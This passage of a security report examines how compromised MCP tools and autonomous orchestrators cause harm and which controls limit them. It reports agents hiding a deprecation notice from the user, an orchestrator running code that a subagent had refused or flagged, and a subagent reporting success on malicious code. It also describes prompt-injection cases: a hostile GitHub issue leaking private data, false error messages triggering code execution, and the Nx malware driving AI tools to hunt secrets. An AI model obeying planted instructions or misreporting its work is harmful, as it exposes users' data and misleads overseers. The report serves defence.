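The user then asked the agent to check the open issues in the public repository. The agent fetched the hostile issue through the GitHub server, followed the instructions in it and read the private repositories. It then put what it had found, including the user's salary, in a pull request in the public repository, where anyone could have read it.

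The model read the issue, used the GitHub tools to read the private repositories, and posted data from them on a public page. The attacker never held a token or ran any code. The GitHub server was genuine and worked as its developers intended, so inspecting its code would not have revealed a problem.

One server provided every tool the attack needed, so isolating it would not have helped either. The server read and wrote using a token that covered both the public and the private repositories. If the token had covered only the public repository, the hostile text could not have led the agent to fetch private data.

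The single staged demonstration proves that such a path exists, but not how often it would work. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic's newer models resisted such attacks much better in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. A user who read each approval request could also have refused the calls to the private repositories.

These four cases do not show that real attackers use only credential paths, because other paths may be harder to detect. At LiteLLM, investigators could follow unexpected workflows and a package that did not match its source code. In the GitHub test, the records would show only the user's own account reading a private repository and opening a pull request, with a token that allowed both.

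## Why can an autonomous orchestrator make a compromised tool more harmful?

An autonomous orchestrator makes most of its tool calls without asking for approval, so a user who would have read the requests can't refuse the suspicious ones. It may also hold permissions for many tools, install new ones, delegate work to other agents, and finish a task before anyone looks at the records. Any of these could increase the harm from a compromised tool, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and attackers have done serious damage without any of them.

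### Many calls without a person looking

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's orchestrator sends payment reminders overnight and makes 100 tool calls before anyone arrives in the morning. One of its tools has a hostile description, and each call has a chance *p* of causing harm. If the calls are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, the chance of at least one harmful call in *n* calls is

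*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 10% after 10 calls, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. If a person checked every call and caught nine out of ten harmful ones, *p* would fall to 0.1% and the chance after 100 calls to about 10%. The 1% is illustrative, since the real value depends on the model and the attack.

The assumption that calls are independent is doubtful. Shaikh and Montaruli's repeated test suggested that an attack's success depends mostly on the set-up and only slightly on luck. Suppose 100 firms each make 100 calls, and a call picked at random has a 1% chance of causing harm. If the calls are independent, about 63 firms would suffer harm, most of them once or twice. In an extreme case, the attack might work at every call in one firm and never in the other 99, so one firm would suffer harm 100 times. The average is one harmful call per firm in both cases.

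If firms differ less sharply and the average is still 1%, between 1% and 63% of firms suffer harm. The formula therefore tends to overestimate how many firms an attack harms and underestimate how badly it harms each of them.

An agent that meets an obstacle often tries another way, so its calls can also depend on earlier calls. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a run in which the orchestrator gave a warning that a file might be unsafe to run. It then made a harmless dummy file to practise on, determined that this wasn't the file the user wanted, and went back to the hostile file and ran it. A person could have stopped the run after the warning, but nobody was monitoring it.

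Longer runs can also lead an agent to content that the user never mentioned. In another of these experiments, the user asked for a description of one harmless file. The system described it, then explored the folder, found a malicious file and ran it.

The formula is less useful when a tool's own code is malicious. The fake Postmark server copied every email, so *p* was 100% and one call was enough. The fake servers for Lighter and Aster fetched their malware before the agent had called any tool. In such cases, autonomy doesn't affect whether the attack works, but it can increase the victim's losses. For example, an orchestrator that sends 500 invoices through the fake Postmark server leaks all of them.

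### The permissions of many tools in one place

Because one model connects all of an agent's tools, hostile text that steers the model can use their combined permissions.

Triedman and colleagues tested this with Crew AI, a framework whose agents can draw on stored information about the user. Instructions in a malicious web page or local file told the system to compile a profile of the user, including their social security number, then download a script and use it to send the profile to the attacker. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack succeeded in 27% of runs that started from a web page and 37% of those that started from a local file. With the smaller GPT-4o mini in every role, the rates were 3% and 42%. The attack required web access, personal data and the ability to run code, and a user might have been comfortable granting each of these separately.

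A software flaw can also turn a narrow permission into a broad one. The Puppeteer MCP server lets an agent operate a web browser. Glow Labs, the research arm of Glow Security, found that a prompt injection could make the server start any other program on the machine instead. According to Help Net Security, the developer had approved only web browsing, but the agent platform applied that approval to the attacker's command too.

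Autonomy leads to broader permissions, because an orchestrator that has to finish long tasks without asking needs its permissions in advance, including some that most tasks never use. Broad permissions are dangerous even without autonomy. An assistant that asks before every step may hold the same tokens as an orchestrator, and anyone who steals them gains the same access, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

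### Choosing and installing tools

A developer who tells a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" leaves the choice of package to the agent. In November 2026, Glow Labs published a study of these choices, using transcripts of real coding sessions. Glow Labs found that agents were installing deprecated MCP servers, which their maintainers no longer support, and named the pattern MCPhantom. In 98% of the sessions examined, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

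Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose badly. The study does show where the outdated names probably came from. Help Net Security doesn't report how many sessions Glow Labs examined.

In the GitHub example, the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic over the one GitHub maintains, although the archived repository carries a notice that no security updates will follow. The same pattern appeared in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and with models from three developers.

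Looking up a package before installing it doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may ignore a warning and not pass it on. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, described a single session in which the agent checked npm, received a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in these old servers, including the one in Puppeteer, and nobody plans to fix them in the archived repository. It had not seen attackers exploit any of them. Glow Labs also counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, but that total includes downloads by people and automated builds, so it doesn't measure how often agents chose the packages.

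These servers are outdated, not malicious, but the study points to an opportunity for attackers. The FakeGit attackers had to create thousands of repositories and hundreds of directory listings to get their projects noticed. An attacker who took over a package that models already suggest from memory would not need to advertise it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week and has six owners on npm. A publishing token stolen from any of them might be enough to put malicious code on many developers' machines, though no one is known to have done this.

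People also install outdated packages, for example by following an old tutorial, but an agent's choice is harder to notice because the developer may never have seen the package's name. The server can also stay in the settings after the session ends and start again the next day.

### Acting on another agent's report

An orchestrator often gives parts of a task to subagents, such as one that reads web pages and another that runs code, and uses their reports to decide what to do next. Triedman and colleagues attacked these reports by putting a false error message in a web page or file, saying that the content would open only if it was run as a program. The subagent that read the message reported it as an ordinary problem, and the system then ran the program.

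Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own legitimate rights on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. The subagent can cause it without being malicious, just by repeating the attacker's text in a report that the orchestrator accepts.

The researchers tested three frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models from OpenAI and Google. They combined three versions of the error message with two wordings of the user's request and ran each variant ten times. The malicious program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, so the researchers changed the code-running agent to record the attempt instead of running the program.

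A single hostile web page led to an attempt in 45% to 64% of runs, according to the paper's averages across models. For AutoGen, however, the paper seems to have swapped the averages for web pages and local files, since each matches the model-by-model results for the other. Recalculating from the individual models gives web-page rates of 67% to 77% for AutoGen, 53% for Crew AI and 49% for MetaGPT.

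OpenAI's models usually refused when a user directly asked for the harmful action. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. The two Gemini models never refused, and carried it out in 37% and 41% of runs. But when the request came through the hostile web page, GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the system. Earlier prompt injections written for single agents worked in at most 1% of runs.

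A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version and labelled it dangerous, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote a warning into the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code.

The orchestrator's freedom to choose the next agent doesn't seem to have been the main weakness, because acting on another agent's report was dangerous even without it. In one AutoGen setting, the agents take turns in a fixed order with no orchestrator choosing between them. By the recalculated averages, this setting was more vulnerable to the web-page attack (77%) than the two settings with an orchestrator (67% and 70%).

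These results come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones. It examined what an orchestrator does when its subagents disagree, but didn't repeat the false-error attack. In each of its 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator has four subagents available, one with a harmful or careless goal and three that work in the user's interest. The risks include malicious skills, hostile web pages and false information in an agent's stored memory.

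The researchers ran eight orchestrator models on up to three agent platforms each, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still took the risky subagent's advice or let it carry out the work 72.0% of the time, averaged over the systems. The table shows results on OpenCode, the only platform on which the researchers tested all eight models. A higher harm score means a worse final state.

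| Orchestrator | Followed the risky subagent despite contradiction | Harm score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | 27.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 17.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.7% | 17.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 34.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 13.6 |

The 72.0% covers only runs in which a contradiction came up, and it is not a rate of harm. The two Kimi models followed the contradicted subagent most often but had the lowest harm scores. The paper classifies 760 runs, less than 3% of all valid runs, as cases where the risky subagent kept control after a contradiction, so some of the percentages may rest on few cases. A language model judged the outcomes, and its verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

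The experiment also tested the labels that tell an orchestrator which model a subagent runs on. Swapping the labels of subagents from the orchestrator's own model family with those of subagents from other families nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with an installed skill, not knowing that it deleted every cache folder. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent falsely labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's own family. Another subagent checked the work only after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

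Consulting more subagents gave the orchestrator better information but often didn't change its decision. When it had to consult all four, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. However, Mao and colleagues gave one subagent a risky goal from the start, so their results don't show how often a compromised tool would corrupt a subagent.

Hostile instructions can also copy themselves from one agent to the next. Triedman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which self-copying instructions led systems running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes another experiment in which a single hostile image spread to more than a million agents. The attacker needed no access to the channels between agents, because each affected agent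 passed the attack on in its normal messages. Such an attack can't spread far in a firm with one orchestrator and two subagents, but even one step may be enough to reach an agent that can send money or run code.

### The Nx attack and its victims' own AI tools

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular system for building software projects. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, that the attackers got in through a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger. The same trigger had exposed the first token in the tj-actions breach. The attackers put commands in the title of a pull request, which the workflow ran, and used this access to steal the project's npm publishing token.

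The malicious versions ran a script during installation. It collected credentials and posted them on the victims' own GitHub accounts, in public repositories whose names began with "s1ngularity-repository". The script also looked for the command-line versions of three AI tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with settings meant to suppress permission prompts and told it to list files that might contain secrets. StepSecurity called this the first documented case of malware using such tools.

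The AI tools often failed to do what the attackers wanted. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) counted 366 systems on which the malware targeted an AI tool, and only 95 of them produced the requested list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reported that Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of attempts failed because it could only access the current working folder by default. Other attempts failed because the user had run out of credit or hadn't finished setting up the tool. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files.

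The attackers kept rewriting their instructions during the attack. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, found at least four versions published within about two hours and tested them on a Mac. A test counted as a success if the tool carried out the search.

| Version of the instructions | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
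| Search presented as authorised security testing | 50% | 100% |
| General file search | 0% | 20% |
| File search that leaves out source code | 50% | 50% |

Most of these percentages come from only a few runs; the 20%, for example, is two successes in ten attempts. They still show why a single value of *p* describes this attack poorly. Claude refused the first version every time and followed the second, while Gemini always followed the first and never completed the third. A firm's risk would have depended mainly on which tool it had installed and which version of Nx it received.

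Wiz found in data from real victims that the second version's mention of security testing led to more refusals, but Claude complied with that version in McCarty's test. Differences between the machines or in how often each researcher ran the instructions could explain the conflicting results, but neither source establishes the cause.

The AI tools added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the more than 20,000 files the AI search had selected. It put the total of verified secrets leaked in the attack at over 2,000, so most came from the ordinary part of the script. The script already ran with the user's rights and could read the usual places where developers keep credentials, so an AI tool could offer only a more flexible search. Such a search might be more useful to an attacker who doesn't know where the victim keeps the data or what form it takes.

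These figures come from security vendors and describe tools from mid-2025. The attackers used the tools for a single search, not as orchestrators that plan a long task. Newer tools might refuse more often, but they might also search better when they comply.

### Speed against human response

The Nx attack also shows how little time people have to respond, even without an orchestrator. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, the first warning appeared on GitHub at 00:30, and npm removed the affected versions at 02:44. The malicious versions were therefore available for a little over four hours, which is consistent with Strumpflohner's account. StepSecurity reported just over five hours, which seems too long.

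Credentials began to leak before anyone could have reacted. GitGuardian dates the first leaked secrets to 00:32:48 on 27 August. If that is Central European Summer Time, they appeared about a minute after the first malicious version. Leaks continued for almost 11 hours after npm removed the packages, presumably because copies were still in use.

The people responsible for the affected accounts reacted even more slowly. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories containing them. On 28 August, the attackers used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. The share of tokens still working dropped to about 5% only after GitHub itself revoked tokens.

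This speed came from ordinary automation. An installation script stole the credentials, and according to Wiz, a simple Python script exposed the private repositories one after another. An orchestrator, like an automated build, would have had no public warning if it installed Nx in the first two hours.

Autonomy can speed up an attack that would otherwise have to wait for a person. At the bookkeeping firm, an employee might take a day to approve a new tool that an orchestrator would install in seconds. Attackers can take much longer to make their own decisions: the tj-actions attacker left a stolen token unused for 95 days, and the October LiteLLM attacker waited eleven days before publishing malware. An agent working for the attacker could have searched the stolen data sooner, though these attackers may have waited on purpose.

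People were also slow before the Nx attack began. The project introduced the vulnerable workflow on 21 August, and a researcher described the problem publicly about six hours later. The Nx team tried to undo the change the next day, but the vulnerable version remained accessible. The attackers used it on 24 August, almost three days after the researcher's post.

### Harm without autonomy

Neither the false Postmark server nor the tj-actions attack needed an agent to make a decision. The Postmark server needed one extra line of code, and the tj-actions attacker needed stolen tokens and movable tags. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 npm packages compromised in three incidents that year, including Nx. In March 2026, TeamPCP moved the tags of the GitHub action for the code scanner KICS in the same way as those of the Trivy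 action.

The Nx attack did more damage than the tj-actions breach, but not because it used AI. Wiz regards the tj-actions breach as closer to a near miss because it was conspicuous, defenders found it quickly, and it didn't expose private repositories. The Nx attackers got most of their secrets with ordinary code, and the tokens they obtained let them make thousands of private repositories public.

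An attacker who uses AI may still depend on familiar weaknesses. The hackerbot-claw campaign exploited workflows that run text from outsiders as commands, a mistake security specialists had warned about for years. According to Datadog Security Labs, existing controls stopped the campaign's attack on one of Datadog's open-source repositories.

Agents can also be the source of malicious code. In tests in 2026, some agents published malicious packages or tried to. Checking a supplier's code wouldn't prevent this, since the harm starts with the agent.

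The experiments described here show that agents pass on hostile instructions and sometimes ignore warnings. None of them tests the same compromised tool both with an autonomous orchestrator and with a person approving each step, so they don't measure how much harm autonomy adds. The difference is probably greatest for attacks through text, where a person could refuse a call, and smallest for malicious code that runs before any call.

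An agent may be safer than a fixed script in one respect, because the model can refuse, as Claude did in almost a quarter of the Nx interactions. But a refusal protects the user only if no other part of the system overrides it. In the Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious, and the orchestrator still had it run.

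## Can review, pinning or signing guarantee what a tool will do?

A model can refuse a harmful call only after someone has connected the tool, so a firm would rather confirm beforehand that the tool is safe. The firm can review the tool's code, pin its version or require a signature. These checks can stop some attacks, but none guarantees what a tool will do, because each covers only part of the tool or only one point in time.

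### What each check establishes

Suppose the bookkeeping firm pays a competent programmer to review its new mail server, and the programmer finds nothing harmful. This version could still contain something harmful that the programmer missed. The review also doesn't cover the next version, or the libraries the server depends on unless the programmer reads those too.

Pinning keeps the firm on the version the programmer read. The server's dependencies can still change, because developers often declare them as a range of versions, such as any release from version 2 upwards. A lock file lists the exact version of every dependency, often with a hash that lets the installer reject a file with different contents. The lock file helps only if the installer uses it.

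A digital signature shows that the publisher held a particular key or account. A build record, or provenance, identifies the source repository and the automated build that produced a package. The firm could use these to reject a package that a thief had uploaded from an unknown machine. But a dishonest developer can sign malware and publish an accurate record of how they built it.

### How an approved tool can change

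The most obvious way a tool can change after review is through a new version. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with changing MCP servers, found that 54.6% of the servers' initial tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. Anyone who reviewed the initial tools would have had to re-review or replace more than half of them.

With a remote server, the firm has no code to pin, and the operator can move the service to a different host. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote address to another host while keeping the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol did not notify clients that had already installed the servers.

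Kraishan also found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers had changed silently, meaning their text or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. In most of these servers, the registry description had changed. That description is a summary of at most 100 characters and is separate from the tool descriptions the model reads, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found that only 3.3% of servers changed this summary within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's percentage excludes servers with a single version and covers up to eleven months. Across the whole registry, 15% of servers had edited their summary.

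An operator can rewrite a tool description after the user has consented, as Invariant Labs did with its "fact of the day" server. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require operators to sign tool descriptions or fix them to a version. Kraishan found no tool descriptions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, so the registry can't be used to check whether a description has changed.

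Finally, a server's dependencies can change even when its version is pinned. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, pinned 16 real servers and sent their 59 tools the same requests repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers. Three of them report weather data, which naturally varies, and a fourth relies on an outside documentation service. The other three began returning different error messages after the researchers reinstalled some servers at the same versions, apparently because the installer had picked up a different release of a library that checks inputs. The change was harmless, but a malicious release could have been installed the same way.

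### Corelight's pinned server

The security company Corelight found many more such changes on an administrator's workstation in its lab, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. One MCP server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its settings pinned one release and nobody had edited them. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the login-token library and the MCP development kit. Corelight is the only source for these numbers.

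The servers on this workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Malicious code in any of the servers' dependencies would have run with that access. Corelight did not report finding any such code.

The AI assistants on the workstation started their servers with `uvx`, which downloads and runs Python packages much as `npx` does for npm. Each line in the settings named an exact version or commit. James Lagermann, who ran the study, found that for one community server, `uvx` skipped the project's lock file. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it selected about 60 packages afresh from PyPI, using the looser list of declared dependencies.

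Users who follow common advice can still have this problem. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends adding a version number to the `uvx` line. This blocks new releases of the server, but not of the packages it depends on. For servers that run in containers, Archestra gives stronger advice. It recommends specifying the image by its digest, a hash that covers everything in the image, including dependencies.

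Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The total doesn't separate these cases, although their exposure is very different, since a user may install a server once but launch it 20 times a day. Lagermann also said that every administrator he had talked to used at least one such server, but he didn't say how many he had talked to.

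Kraishan's scanner flagged unpinned dependencies in only 3% of the servers it examined, compared with Corelight's 66%. This is probably because the scanner looked only for dependencies with no version limit. A server that accepts a range of versions could pass Kraishan's check but still be among the 23 servers Corelight counted.

To test a remedy, Corelight froze five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly instead of through the launcher, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the list from installation day every time. The test was short and limited to one company's machines. It shows that freezing can keep the dependencies fixed, but not that the frozen code was safe.

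### A hijacked release that lasts three hours

Corelight's data allow a rough estimate of how likely a pinned but unfrozen server is to pick up a malicious dependency. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week and mostly reused copies it had already built. Still, the cache held 19 builds of the same release, or about one every two days if they were spread over the full 35 days. Suppose an attacker then hijacks one of the server's dependencies for three hours.

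The average rate is 19 / (35 × 24), or about 0.0226 rebuilds an hour. The chance that a rebuild falls within the three hours is therefore about

3 × 0.0226 ≈ 0.068

or roughly 7%. Among 100 such machines, the expected number that fetch the malicious release is 100 × 0.068, or about 7.

The estimate assumes that rebuilds are equally likely at any hour and unrelated to the attacker's timing. It also assumes that the server's declared version range allows the newest release, that every rebuild takes it, and that all 100 machines rebuild as often as Corelight's. The true rate may be higher, because the cache may not have kept every build.

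The first assumption matters most. If all 19 rebuilds took place during 25 eight-hour working days, a release available for three working hours would reach about 28 of the 100 machines, and one available only overnight would reach none.

The expected number holds even if the machines don't rebuild independently, but the range of outcomes changes. If one central system rebuilds all 100 machines at the same moment, either all of them will fetch the malicious release or none will. The 7% also applies only once an attacker has hijacked a suitable package, so it isn't the firm's overall risk of an attack.

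Some real attacks have lasted less than three hours and others more. A malicious version of the Nx Console extension was available for only 11 minutes in May 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026). The October version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for 104 minutes, which would give a machine like Corelight's about a 4% chance of downloading it. If the launcher had fetched new dependencies at each of its 162 weekly starts instead of using its cache, a three-hour attack would have coincided with almost three starts on average.

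### The cost of frozen code

Freezing a server, like pinning a GitHub action to a hash, also keeps out security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them relevant to security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes this as a general conflict between keeping software reproducible and keeping it current, and notes that pinned dependencies go stale unless someone has a policy for updating them.

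Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A small firm would struggle to do the same, partly because it may receive no warnings. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found no standard configuration file that a program could scan for MCP servers and no database of their vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reported that the four flaws Glow Labs found in old reference servers have no entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, so ordinary dependency scanners miss them.

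With a dependency cooldown, the installer accepts only releases that have been public for a set time, such as a week, which gives others a chance to discover a malicious release first. William Woodruff argues in a post listed by the security newsletter tl;dr sec that everyone should use cooldowns. Willison describes a related `uvx` setting that ignores anything published after a chosen date. Users can change the date to get newer packages.

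Cooldowns also delay fixes, so a firm needs a way to exempt urgent ones. A cooldown only helps if somebody finds the malicious code during the wait. A week would have been long enough for both LiteLLM attacks, but an attacker who expects cooldowns could publish code that stays inactive for longer.

### Signatures, build records and names

Build records would be most useful against attacks like the one on LiteLLM in March 2026. Users' installers could have rejected the packages that the attackers uploaded with stolen credentials if they had required a record showing that each package was built from LiteLLM's own repository. In the October attack, an accurate build record might have revealed that the package came from a copied repository, but only to someone who noticed the extra hyphen in its name.

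Attackers can also produce valid build records. StepSecurity found that the Nx Console malware contained code to sign packages and generate these records. The Hacker News reported that, combined with stolen npm tokens, this would have let the attackers publish altered packages that looked like verified builds. StepSecurity was describing what the malware could do, not packages it had seen the attackers publish.

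The firm can get similar information more easily from a package's name. On npm, the scope, which is the part of the name before the slash, belongs to a particular account or organisation. The real Claude Code package is `@anthropic-ai/claude-code`. In October 2025, the security company Safety found malware in `@chatgptclaude_club/claude-code`, which contained the real program and three extra files.

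The fake package could link to the real project's GitHub repository because npm doesn't check such details. Paul McCarty of Safety said that many users wrongly think npm has verified the link, according to MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025). Another package, described in OSV's *Malicious code in @cometix/claude-code (npm)*, named Anthropic as its author and copied the official instructions. Both packages had the wrong scope, so a program that compared it with the official one would have rejected them. Such a check can't help if an attacker takes over the real account.

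### Hashes of descriptions and tests of behaviour

A firm can also check for changes each time it connects to a server. The program mcpseal records a hash of every tool definition and compares it with what the server sends later. If a definition has changed, mcpseal blocks it and shows the user the old and new descriptions. mcp-lock records the version and hash of the server's package instead.

A hash check would have exposed the rewritten description in the WhatsApp demonstration. But correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash just as a malicious edit does, so somebody still has to read the new text. A signed definition would also identify the signer, but an operator who turns hostile can sign the new version.

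Bharti used the summaries in the MCP Registry to test whether the firm could save work by rechecking only the servers that change often. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of later description changes, even among servers already in the registry. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly checking the whole registry to catch new arrivals.

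If a tool's code changes but its definition doesn't, the definition's hash stays the same, so Chen and colleagues check the tool's behaviour. Their system, ProbeID, records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test requests and later compares a tool's responses with them. In one experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks while impostor tools gave it false values. The false values reached 15 tasks without ProbeID and 9 with it. When all the tools were genuine, ProbeID refused no calls.

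ProbeID did worse on the real servers. When the researchers applied a fixed rule to the 59 tools, the rule accepted four of the seven that had changed, and for three of those it had only one test request to compare. An attacker could also write a tool that recognises test requests and behaves normally during them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ProbeID can't detect a tool that copies data elsewhere while giving the usual answers.

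### How reliable are scanners?

Scanners search a server's descriptions or code for signs of danger. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack and tested two scanners on them. One, mcp-scan, caught only four servers, all with poisoned descriptions. It also had to launch a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code would run before the scan finished.

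*VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 without. The scanner flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers (27%) and 32 of the others (25%). An alert was therefore almost no evidence that a server was vulnerable. If 10 of 1,000 servers were vulnerable, a scanner with these rates would flag about three of them and about 244 of the others.

The test was hard for Cisco's scanner because it judged tools by their descriptions, and the flaws were in the code. The test also used vulnerable servers rather than malicious ones. The paper's own scanner missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms, but it was built to find these kinds of flaws, and its developers ran the comparison.

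*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner offline on the tool lists of tampered servers and concluded that the scanner couldn't replace a detector trained for the task.

Kraishan checked a sample of the census scanner's alerts by hand, and 56% were correct. The share ranged from 17% for alerts about command injection, where an outsider's text can run as a command, to 93% for unpinned dependencies. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a separate study in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts. A firm could reasonably block a server automatically for an unpinned dependency, but a programmer would need to check most other alerts.

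The census scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers whose code it examined, though Kraishan notes that it could have missed disguised instructions. The result still suggests that obvious poisoning of the kind researchers have demonstrated is rare in the official registry, at least among servers with public code.

### Lists of approved tools

An allow-list names the tools an organisation permits and blocks all others. It would stop a coding agent from installing an abandoned server whose name it learned from its training data. For the tools on the list, it offers no more protection than the checks behind each approval.

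The security firm Bishop Fox recommends that companies keep an internal registry, treat community packages as untrusted, pin what they approve and review it again before each update. Docker does some of this for its public catalogue of MCP servers. It pins each local server to a specific commit, audits the code with AI agents and labels servers by how much it trusts the publisher.

An allowlist that contains only names lets every later version through. To prevent this, the list has to include a version or hash, and someone has to approve each update. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences for MCP mostly concentrate on individual tools and leave registries and the supply chain less protected. A company can fill part of that gap with an internal registry.

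### Which checks would have stopped the known attacks?

The fake Postmark server and the tampered-with Claude Code extension call for different checks because an impostor published the server, while the extension had a real publisher.

| Check | postmark-mcp | Claude Code extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code review at first installation | Only if the user started with a malicious version | No, for users who had installed an earlier version |
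| Pinning to an earlier version | Yes | Yes, with automatic updates off |
| Lock file for dependencies | No, the line was in the server's own code | No, the code was in the extension itself |
| Signature | No, the developer could have signed it | Yes, if only Anthropic's key counted and the attacker didn't have it |
| Check of the publisher | Yes, if the user asked Postmark | No |
| Hash of tool definitions | No, they had not changed | Does not apply |
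| Test of the tool's answers | No, the blind copy didn't affect them | Probably not, since the extension otherwise looked normal |
| Allow-list of names | Only if the approver checked the publisher | No, for firms that had approved the extension |
| Seven-day cooldown | No, Koi reported it after eight days | Yes, it was available for 11 hours |

Reviewing every update could have caught both changes. The Postmark change was one readable line. Help Net Security reported that the addition to the extension was in a file of compressed code. A reviewer could have found it by comparing the file with Anthropic's own copy, but few users would do that for an automatic update.

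The entry for signatures is uncertain because Cursor has not explained how the attacker got in. A signature made by the marketplace would not have protected users if the attacker controlled the marketplace's signing system. According to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), Cursor shut down the whole marketplace as a precaution, although it said no other extension was affected.

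Pinning is the only check in the table that would have stopped both attacks without assumptions about the publisher or the signing key, but only for users who already had a clean version. A new user who installed and pinned `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious line of code. Existing users would also have had to update eventually, and pinning would not have helped them determine whether the next version was safe.

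## How can the damage from a compromised tool be limited?

The bookkeeping firm's mail server may turn out to be hostile even after the firm has reviewed it, pinned its version and checked its publisher. The attacker's gains then depend on the paths that lead out of that server in the access graph. The firm can remove many of these paths in advance. Some controls cut credential paths, others cut instruction paths, and few cut both.

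### Tokens with less power

A token with narrow permissions limits what a thief can do. If the mail server's token permits sending but not reading, an attacker who copies it can send mail as the firm but can't read a password-reset message and use it to get into the firm's web hosting account.

A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. In the tj-actions breach, the attacker used the SpotBugs maintainer's token 95 days after stealing it and the second developer's token after about eight hours. The attacker was still using the tj-bot-actions token almost three days after stealing it. If every token had expired after a day, the SpotBugs maintainer's token would have been useless by the time the attacker tried it, and the tj-bot-actions token would have stopped working about two days before agentkit ran the malicious code. A one-hour limit would also have made the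 second developer's token useless, unless the attacker had acted faster.

Short lifetimes help little while the hostile server is still running, because the platform keeps supplying it with fresh tokens.

A token can also name the one server it is for, called its audience. The current MCP specification requires clients to name the server when they request a token, and requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a hostile remote weather server tries to use the token it received from the firm's client on a remote accounting server, the accounting server must reject it because the token names the weather server.

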